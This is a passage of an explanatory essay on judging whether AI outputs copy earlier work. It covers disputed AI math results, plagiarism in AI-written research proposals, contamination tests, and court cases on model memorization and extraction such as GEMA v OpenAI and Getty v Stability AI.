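The count of new answers fell from nine as the team searched further and consulted outside experts, because of problems with the literature rather than mathematical mistakes. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty. The answer to problem 1089, for example, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that Erdős had asked the question.

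Aletheia found a simple counterexample for Problem 397, and GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from the 2012 selection test for China's mathematical olympiad team. The two systems may have agreed because the counterexample is easy to find, or because both had learned the olympiad solution. We would expect the same counterexample in either case, so the match barely favours one explanation over the other.

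Sometimes a result is new but its method has a precedent. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote that AI had solved problem 728 more or less autonomously and that the result was apparently new, but that people had located similar results with similar proofs. Kevin Barreto, who worked on that solution and three others by GPT-5.2 Pro, says that all four closely follow earlier human arguments. One resembles an informal argument a user had posted in the problem's discussion thread on Bloom's site.

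### Disputes over credit in 2026

More important results have raised the same question. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results from its Astra model and said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that mathematicians soon found recent sources for two of the results. One result improves the best estimate of how tightly balls can be packed in very high dimensions. Its proof relies on an argument from a 2016 paper by Steven Miller and a collaborator. OpenAI presented the argument as its own in its paper, which Miller calls research misconduct.

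The other result proves that some groups (a kind of algebraic structure) are not "sofic", which means that simpler groups cannot approximate them in a certain way. Its key step combines ideas from a 2016 paper and a 2019 paper. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, nevertheless called the result "creative". Francesco Fournier-Facio, another specialist, says that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to credit these ideas in their paper and blames the company's publicity for leaving them out. OpenAI has since corrected its announcement.

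Miller has a strong complaint about the missing citation, because authors are expected to search the literature however they found their proof. But the missing citation does not show whether Astra learned the argument from his paper. A model trained on the mathematical literature has very likely seen a ten-year-old paper or something based on it, but having had access to the argument does not establish that the model used it.

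A source can also be unpublished. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on related problems for almost a year. They had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on those sessions. He says he got no answer, in a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026).

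OpenAI then said that it had not accessed the pair's data to find the proof. But according to Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, the company could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models. In a later, firmer statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, OpenAI said that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. Those two months include the pair's breakthrough on August 15, but not their earlier drafts.

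Any resemblance could have other explanations. OpenAI started its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and Buckmaster suspects that it also heard which approach he and Alpöge were using. Both teams could have drawn on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who originally developed the approach used in OpenAI's proof, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says the two teams' approaches appear to be different. If the teams share only the published approach, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying. Finding a detail in OpenAI's proof that otherwise appears only in the private drafts would be much stronger evidence.

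### AI-written research proposals

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts on language technology to presume that AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to search for the sources. The 50 documents included 36 new proposals, written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on subjects the experts knew well, and 14 examples that other researchers had published to show what AI could do. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if it took a significant part of its method from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then emailed the researchers who wrote the suspected sources and adjusted the scores to reflect their replies.

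The source authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24%). Including six more whose source authors could not be reached raises the share to 36%. Every step of one proposal had a counterpart in a 2023 paper; its "resonance graph", for example, corresponded to the paper's weighted adjacency matrix. Reviewers in an earlier study had missed the connection, probably because they were judging novelty and feasibility rather than looking for a source.

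Telling experts to presume plagiarism can lead them to make accusations that don't hold up. Gupta and Pruthi's figures imply that source authors commented on 18 accusations and lowered the scores of six to 3 or below. The experts didn't examine human-written proposals under the same instructions. Human researchers often combine two or three existing methods too, so without that control we can't tell how much of the 24% is peculiar to AI.

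The study also doesn't show that the model relied on memory. The program that produced the new proposals first retrieved related papers from an academic search engine, so the copied method may have been in the model's input.

To test automatic detectors, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. They then measured how many of these copies two models could detect:

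| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and an academic search engine | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

The main difficulty is finding the right paper to compare against. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, and OpenScholar, a research search system, detected none of the 36 copies that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. Every proposal in these tests was a copy, so the results don't include a false-positive rate, and a program that called everything plagiarism would have scored 100%.

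### No earlier solution on record

A model cannot have copied a complete proof that nobody had written. Our confidence that nobody had written it depends on how hard people have looked. An "open" label on Bloom's site roughly meant that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution and found none. The evidence is much stronger for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because mathematicians had wanted a proof for so long that an earlier one could hardly have gone unnoticed. Alpöge, working with Claude, proved it in November 2026 and released the proof in Lean, which lets a computer check every step.

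A new proof can still contain known parts. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Shurui Liu (2026) writes in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because its method is so novel. But the model's contribution was to apply established tools of algebraic number theory, namely number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument, to a geometric problem. Because no earlier solution existed, the model can't have copied the whole proof, but an investigator would still have to check each important step for an uncredited source.

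The route a proof takes can provide further evidence. Mathematicians had failed for 60 years to solve another Erdős problem. Physics World reports that they had all started from Erdős's own probabilistic framing, but the language model took a different route and needed less than a page. It evidently did not just extend their failed attempts. According to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* (2026), the mathematicians Tao and Jared Lichtman already see other uses for the idea. Experts' surprise is good evidence that an idea was new to the people working on a problem, though it could still have come from another field.

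### Models whose data end before the discovery

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a stricter test, quoted in Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, in which an AI system is trained only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis intends this as a test of artificial general intelligence, but it would also test independent discovery. An early cutoff removes the theory and every textbook, lecture and popular article based on it, so nobody has to trace which texts stem from Einstein's papers.

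A model that succeeded would still have built on earlier work. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and argued that gravity bends light, and the geometry he later used was decades old. The researchers would have to keep later material, such as a modern preface to an old book, out of the training data and avoid giving hints in their questions. Failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from before 1911 than developers now use to train large models, and the model might fail because it was generally weak.

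A more practical version tests current models on recent, unpublished results. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians in a project called First Proof released ten lemmas (intermediate results) from their current research. Liu reports that experts judged about five of an OpenAI model's proofs correct, and that most assessors accepted six of Aletheia's.

Liu's group ran a similar test in May 2026, when Ronnie Cheng delayed posting a finished paper on matroids, which are structures studied in combinatorics. The delay kept the paper's text out of training data and web search results. GPT-5.5 Pro made no progress on the paper's main results, but Danus, a team of AI agents that uses the same generation of models, proved them in about five days.

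These tests rule out copying the unpublished proof, as long as its ideas had not already spread through talks or drafts, but they don't rule out a close precedent that the mathematicians had missed. They also test only part of a discovery, because Cheng had already worked out which statements were true and worth proving, and the agents received those statements in the prompt. Hassabis's test would be more demanding if the model also had to come up with the question.

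### Altered problems

An investigator can also change a problem so that a remembered answer no longer works. For example, if a model gives the value of 2 to the power of 100, the investigator could ask for 3 to the power of 67. A correct answer shows that the model can do this kind of calculation, but it could still have remembered the first answer.

A model's failure on an altered problem is ambiguous too, because the alteration can make the problem harder. Erdős problem 654 is about whether, among *n* points of which no four lie on a circle, some point must have nearly *n* different distances to the others. Aletheia found a counterexample with all the points on two crossing lines. It got the answer wrong on a version that also forbids three points on a line. That failure doesn't suggest that Aletheia had remembered the first answer, because the extra condition rules out the simple two-line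 construction.

With many problems, controls can separate the effect of recall from the effect of altering a problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves 80% of well-known problems but only 60% of altered versions. On comparable problems written after its training ended, it solves 65% of the originals and 50% of the altered versions. Alteration alone therefore lowers the success rate by about 15 percentage points, so only about 5 points of the 20-point drop can be attributed to recall. This estimate applies to the whole set of problems and cannot establish whether the model recalled the solution to any particular one.

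Even a perfect score on altered problems would not show that the model had invented its method. Students who learn a technique from a textbook can apply it to new exercises, and a model can do the same with a technique from a paper.

### Shared choices and errors

When two proofs use the same method, the most useful details to compare are those the problem did not require, just as shared misprints can show that one directory was copied from another.

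Aletheia's counterexample to problem 654 contains such a detail. It places points at powers of 2 along one line and powers of 3 along the other, both starting from the tenth power. Another mathematician might well choose 2 and 3 too, since they are the smallest primes, but the proof works just as well starting from the third power. If an earlier paper also started from the tenth, that would be much better evidence of a connection than a shared use of two lines. The match would still not show whether the model learned the construction from that paper or from another source.

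Errors can be even more revealing, but they are easy to misread. For problem 652, Aletheia relied on a theorem by János Pach and Micha Sharir about how often points can lie on curves. It gave two exponents in the formula as 2/3 and 2/3 instead of the 3/5 and 4/5 in their 1998 paper. It also cited a 1992 theorem that Feng's team could not find. An older document with the same false citation would be a strong candidate for the source. A document that shared only the wrong exponents would be weaker evidence, because those exponents are correct in a famous theorem about straight lines and two authors could confuse the theorems independently.

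A proof's citations are not a reliable guide to its sources either. Liu describes an agent that needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. Its instructions required it to quote every cited result in full, so it avoided the book and cited a survey instead. The survey's version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed.

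## What courts and legislators accept as proof that a model copied

With human authors, judges usually infer copying from access and resemblance, because nobody has a record of what went through the author's mind. Developers, however, can keep records of a model's training. Anyone who has the training corpus can search it for a novel to check whether the model had access to it, instead of guessing from a measure of popularity such as YouTube views.

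Access is also weaker evidence of copying for a model than for a person. Large models train on so much published writing that they have had access to most well-known works, but they memorize only some of them. Llama trained on *Sandman Slim*, for instance, but hardly any of the novel can be extracted from it.

A model can't testify about how it wrote something. If a user asks a chatbot where a sentence came from, its answer is also generated text and may name the wrong source. The developer's engineers can testify about which data they collected, but they usually don't know why a particular sentence appeared. The nearest equivalent to the Bee Gees' work tape is a log of the prompt and any web pages the system retrieved.

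Lawyers can run experiments on a model that they couldn't run on George Harrison to find out how he wrote "My Sweet Lord." An expert can give the model the same prompt a thousand times and then repeat the test with control texts. Running so many trials makes it easy to report only the best result. The expert has to record which version of the model produced the result, because developers replace models and add filters that block long quotations. A failure to reproduce an output a year later therefore doesn't show that the earlier model couldn't have produced it.

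What a plaintiff has to prove depends on the act in dispute. Developers copy works when they assemble a dataset, and their records can prove this without any model output. Extraction is the main evidence that the finished model contains a copy. A complaint about an output needs evidence that connects that output with the work.

### GEMA v OpenAI

In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court accepted extraction as proof that a model contained copies. The plaintiff, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had prompted ChatGPT and obtained its members' lyrics, some exact and some slightly altered. The suit covered nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the prompts were as simple as a request for the chorus of "Atemlos".

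The parties agreed that the training data included the lyrics. The court compared the outputs with the originals and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the matches to be coincidence. It concluded that the models had memorized the lyrics, and that a lyric memorized in a model is a reproduction under German copyright law.

OpenAI objected that ChatGPT essentially strings together likely words and doesn't always give the same answer. The court was right not to accept this objection, because random sampling produces some variation even when a model has memorized a lyric. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* adds that the court thought it irrelevant that the model stores works as probability values, because the lyrics can be retrieved from those values.

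The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. It accepted that responsibility could shift to a user who "provoked" them, but GEMA had not done so with its simple prompts. The simplicity of the prompts was also evidence that the lyrics came from the model, because a prompt that contains only a song's title can't have supplied them.

Retrieval is the most important alternative explanation to rule out in a test like this. Meese notes that the lyrics were not freely available online, or at least not with permission, but a chatbot that can browse could have found them on an unlicensed lyrics site. Anyone repeating the test should turn off web search and keep the logs.

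The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court, and Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* described it as under appeal in August 2026.

### Shorter passages and disputed training data

The argument from length and complexity is sound for a whole lyric but weakens as the match gets shorter. In the Wikipedia experiment, OLMo 2 32B completed 1.84% of the control passages at ten tokens and almost none at 50. A line of a pop song may well be easier to predict than a line of Wikipedia, because rhyme narrows the choice of words and many songs use stock phrases.

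Repetition can also make a match look longer than it is. Once a model has written a chorus, it can copy the later choruses from its own output. An expert who counts matching words should therefore count each repeated line once.

Even when the parties agree on what the training data contained, a short match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from the work in question. The model could have learned it elsewhere, as with the Obama quotation in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book or a line that a song borrows from a nursery rhyme.

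The comparison might have been enough even if OpenAI had denied training on the lyrics. Meese reports that it convinced the court "even without knowledge of the specific training data". This is reasonable for long matches, because producing a full lyric from its title is strong evidence that the model trained on some copy. The match doesn't show which copy, but every copy of an original lyric derives from the songwriter's work. Which copy it was would matter if the complaint were about how the developer obtained it, for example by getting past a paywall.

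The same court ruled largely for GEMA again in July 2026, against Suno, which makes a music generator. The case concerned six musical works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno had "undisputedly" trained on them and that the model reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts. So the court did not have to decide in either case what it would do if a developer disputed its training data.

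Melodies are harder to compare than words. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the judges conducted their own musicological analysis. This avoids a contest between paid experts. But a judge who finds that two melodies match still needs to know how often the generator would match a song it never trained on. An expert could estimate that rate by using the same kind of prompt for songs released after training. The Suno judgment is not final either, according to CMS.

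### Getty v Stability AI

A week before the first GEMA judgment, the High Court in London reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued the model's developer, Stability AI. During the trial Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs, but still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" of its pictures and that importing it into the United Kingdom was therefore unlawful. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model did not store or reproduce the pictures.

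The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. GEMA had outputs that matched each of its nine lyrics, whereas Getty argued that the model was an infringing copy because making it had involved copying, even if it contained no pictures. Smith therefore didn't have to decide what a successful extraction would prove. Stable Diffusion does reproduce some of its training pictures, and the owner of one of those pictures would have a stronger case than Getty.

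Extracting one picture from a model is weak evidence that the model contains copies of the millions of others it trained on, so a claimant needs evidence about each work. *Getty* does not establish that models never contain copies, nor does *GEMA* establish that they contain everything they trained on.

### Does extraction prove that a model contains a copy?

United States law defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed and from which it can be perceived or reproduced, "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device". In *The Files are in the Computer* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work meets this definition. In their view, the model already contains the work after training, and a prompt only retrieves it. Their argument covers only near-exact copies of a substantial part of a particular training text.

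Lemley and Cooper also treat extraction as evidence that a model has stored a work, but with limits, because the Llama model that reproduced almost all of the first *Harry Potter* book did not do the same with *Sandman Slim*.

*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) replies that the person who writes the prompt supplies part of the information. This is obvious when the prompt contains the passage and asks the model to repeat it. Someone who picks the right output from many also supplies information.

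A calculation with invented numbers can separate the two contributions. Suppose that a comparable model that never trained on a passage gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ after a certain prompt. The disputed model might give it one of these probabilities after the same prompt:

| Probability under the disputed model | Information added by training | Information still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2⁻¹ | 199 bits | 1 bit |
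| 2⁻²⁰ | 180 bits | 20 bits |
| 2⁻¹⁹⁰ | 10 bits | 190 bits |

In the first row, the passage appears in every second output, so the user hardly has to choose. In the second row, it appears in about one in a million outputs. Someone who already knows the passage and picks it out of a million attempts has supplied 20 bits, but training supplied nine times as much. In the last row, the user would have to supply almost all the information, which would take more attempts than anyone could make. Any words of the passage that the prompt contains help both models, so they don't count as memorization.

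The objection is therefore right that an output alone doesn't show how much the model contributed. But a long extraction from a short prompt is still evidence of copying, especially when the same procedure fails on control texts the model wasn't trained on.

The objection is harder to answer as a point about law. With enough controls, an expert can show that a model memorized a passage that no user would obtain in the lifetime of the universe, as Cooper and colleagues found for much of *The Da Vinci Code*. The passage has clearly affected the model's parameters, but it is doubtful that anyone can "reproduce" it from the model in the ordinary sense. We can't use statistics to decide how many attempts the law should allow.

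### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union shows what happens when evidence of training is missing. The publisher Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, says Google trained its Gemini models on its articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The company relies on a separate EU right for press publishers, not on copyright in the articles.

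On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended that the Court of Justice of the European Union decline to answer the questions about training, partly because there was no evidence that Google had used the articles for it (*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?*, an earlier comment on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, had called the link between the training question and the facts of the case "spurious at best".

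But Gemini can also fetch web pages while answering. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) accepted that the chatbot had "presumably" used the articles in this way, so the questions about its answers could proceed.

Like Company's one example is odd evidence of copying. Its site had reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user asked Gemini to summarize the site's article about Kozsó's plan to introduce dolphins into the lake. Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), none of this was in the article. The figures are also inconsistent, since a full rectangular pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

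The question had already supplied the name of the site, the singer and the plan. A model could have invented the rest without reading the article, so the answer is weak evidence of retrieval. Google's logs would be much better evidence.

Szpunar would find that a chatbot's answer infringed the publisher's right only if it reused the article's form of expression so recognizably that the reader no longer needed the original. Shared facts would not be enough, but a paraphrase could still infringe. It also matters whether the chatbot bypassed a paywall or another technical barrier to reach the article, which access records might show.

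He would usually find that a chatbot makes an article available to the public only if the article's expression is "systematically" recognizable in answers to related questions. One striking answer could hardly prove that, so a publisher would have to ask many questions, choose them before seeing the answers, and report how often the article's expression appeared.

Advocate General Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the judges, who began deliberating after he gave it. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) mentions that two more Hungarian cases about generative AI are pending before the same court.

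### The evidence against OpenAI in New York

The difference between training and retrieval also matters in the American litigation. In April 2025, about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI were consolidated before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, the parties asked him to rule without a trial on whether the training was fair use and on related claims.

The news publishers' motion covers only training, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). In its October response, OpenAI says that its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 verbatim reproductions, and that experts for the publishers also found very low rates. OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing pretraining with ChatGPT's web browsing.

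The distinction is sound, because a sentence that ChatGPT copied from a page it had just opened is no evidence that the model memorized the article. The count of 24 alone doesn't show how many reproductions came from memory rather than browsing, so someone would have to check the logs of each conversation. Browsing can still give a publisher grounds for complaint, as Szpunar's opinion shows for European law.

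OpenAI also says that it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains. This is relevant to access but doesn't rule it out, because a domain filter removes pages by address and would miss an article republished on another site.

#### What a low rate shows

Twenty-four reproductions in 20 million conversations is 1.2 per million. If the sample was random and the expert missed nothing, the true rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million. At a hypothetical 500 million ChatGPT conversations a day, 1.2 per million would mean 600 reproductions a day. A judge might weigh such a number when deciding how far ChatGPT's outputs replace the publishers' articles.

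The rate depends heavily on what people ask. The denominator includes all conversations, most of which have nothing to do with a newspaper article. The rate could be far higher among users who ask for the text of a particular article.

The figure is also of very little use in deciding whether a given match was copied. It estimates how often a conversation contains a match, while a dispute about one output concerns the chance that the match came from the publisher's article. The figure would be the same whether all 24 matches were copies or none were.

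OpenAI can't use the rarity of matches to show that a particular long match was an accident. If anything, a low rate is evidence against coincidence, because if ordinary prediction often produced long passages of news articles, the expert should have found many more than 24. The best comparison would be with conversations about the same events, since a prompt that names the people and the place makes some sentences much more likely.

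Base rates matter before anyone has checked a match, because most of the conversations a detector flags may be false alarms. Once an expert confirms that an output contains several hundred consecutive words of an article, the strength of that match matters much more than how many conversations contain no match.

#### The state of the case

Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments* reports that the publishers have asked Stein not to rule that training is fair use. On 6 November he allowed outside organizations to file 56 briefs. He had not ruled five days later, when Hendrix (2026) described the case in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. A ruling on fair use may leave the evidence about individual outputs largely untested, because fair use can excuse copying that nobody disputes.

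### Language models as expert witnesses' tools

In the Mosaic litigation in California, authors are suing the AI company Databricks and its subsidiary MosaicML. One dispute in the case is about an expert who used a language model to judge memorization. Using a model is attractive because it can check thousands of outputs that no expert has time to read, and it can detect altered copies that an exact search would miss.

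An expert who uses a language model to compare texts still needs an error rate for its results to satisfy Rule 702. The model might mistake a shared plot for shared wording, or recognize a famous book because it has itself memorized the book. Its answers may also change with the wording of the instructions.

The expert could test the method by mixing the disputed outputs with control outputs about comparable books that the defendant's model never trained on. The expert shouldn't tell the judging model which are which. If the judging model also finds memorization in 15% of the controls, a positive verdict on a disputed output is much weaker evidence. For word-for-word matches, ordinary software that counts matching words is better, because the other side can repeat the count and get the same number.

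### Presumptions of use

Copying is harder for plaintiffs to prove in all these cases because the developer has the corpus and the logs. Some legislators want to shift the burden of proof. A bill that French senators introduced in December 2025 would create a presumption that an AI system had used a protected work if an indication from the system's development, deployment or output made that use plausible. The developer could rebut the presumption.

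In March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution that supports a presumption of use where developers fail to meet their transparency obligations. The resolution is not binding and doesn't change the burden of proof in any court.

The case for a presumption is that the developer can usually check whether a book was in the training data much more cheaply than its author can. An author who finds a suspicious paragraph may need an expensive expert just to estimate the answer, whereas a developer with an indexed corpus can search for the book. A presumption also removes any advantage a developer might gain by keeping no records.

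The argument against a "plausible" standard is that it may let through many false accusations. Suppose one in ten of the works people complain about was in the training data, and an author's evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 4, like the ten-token matches on Wikipedia. The chance that the author's work was in the training data then rises from 10% to about 31%. Many people would call that plausible, although the accusation is still more likely to be false than true.

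For example, a judge could easily take the high probability that Phi 4 assigns to the Obama quotation as a sign that Microsoft had used Coates's book. The presumption would be wrong, but Microsoft could rebut it with its training records.

Other defendants would find this harder. A small company that builds its product on another firm's model may not have the training data, and a developer that lawfully deleted an old corpus can't search it. Even a full search can miss altered copies, so a court would have to decide how thorough a search is enough. If defendants could rebut a presumption only with a complete corpus, those without one would be held liable because they lack the records.

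The Parliament's approach avoids some of these false positives because a developer that makes the required disclosures would not face the presumption. The French wording is more useful to an author who doubts that the disclosure is complete. Under either approach, a judge should apply the presumption only to whether the developer used the work. An unrebutted claim that a novel was in the training data doesn't show that the model memorized the novel or that a disputed paragraph came from it.
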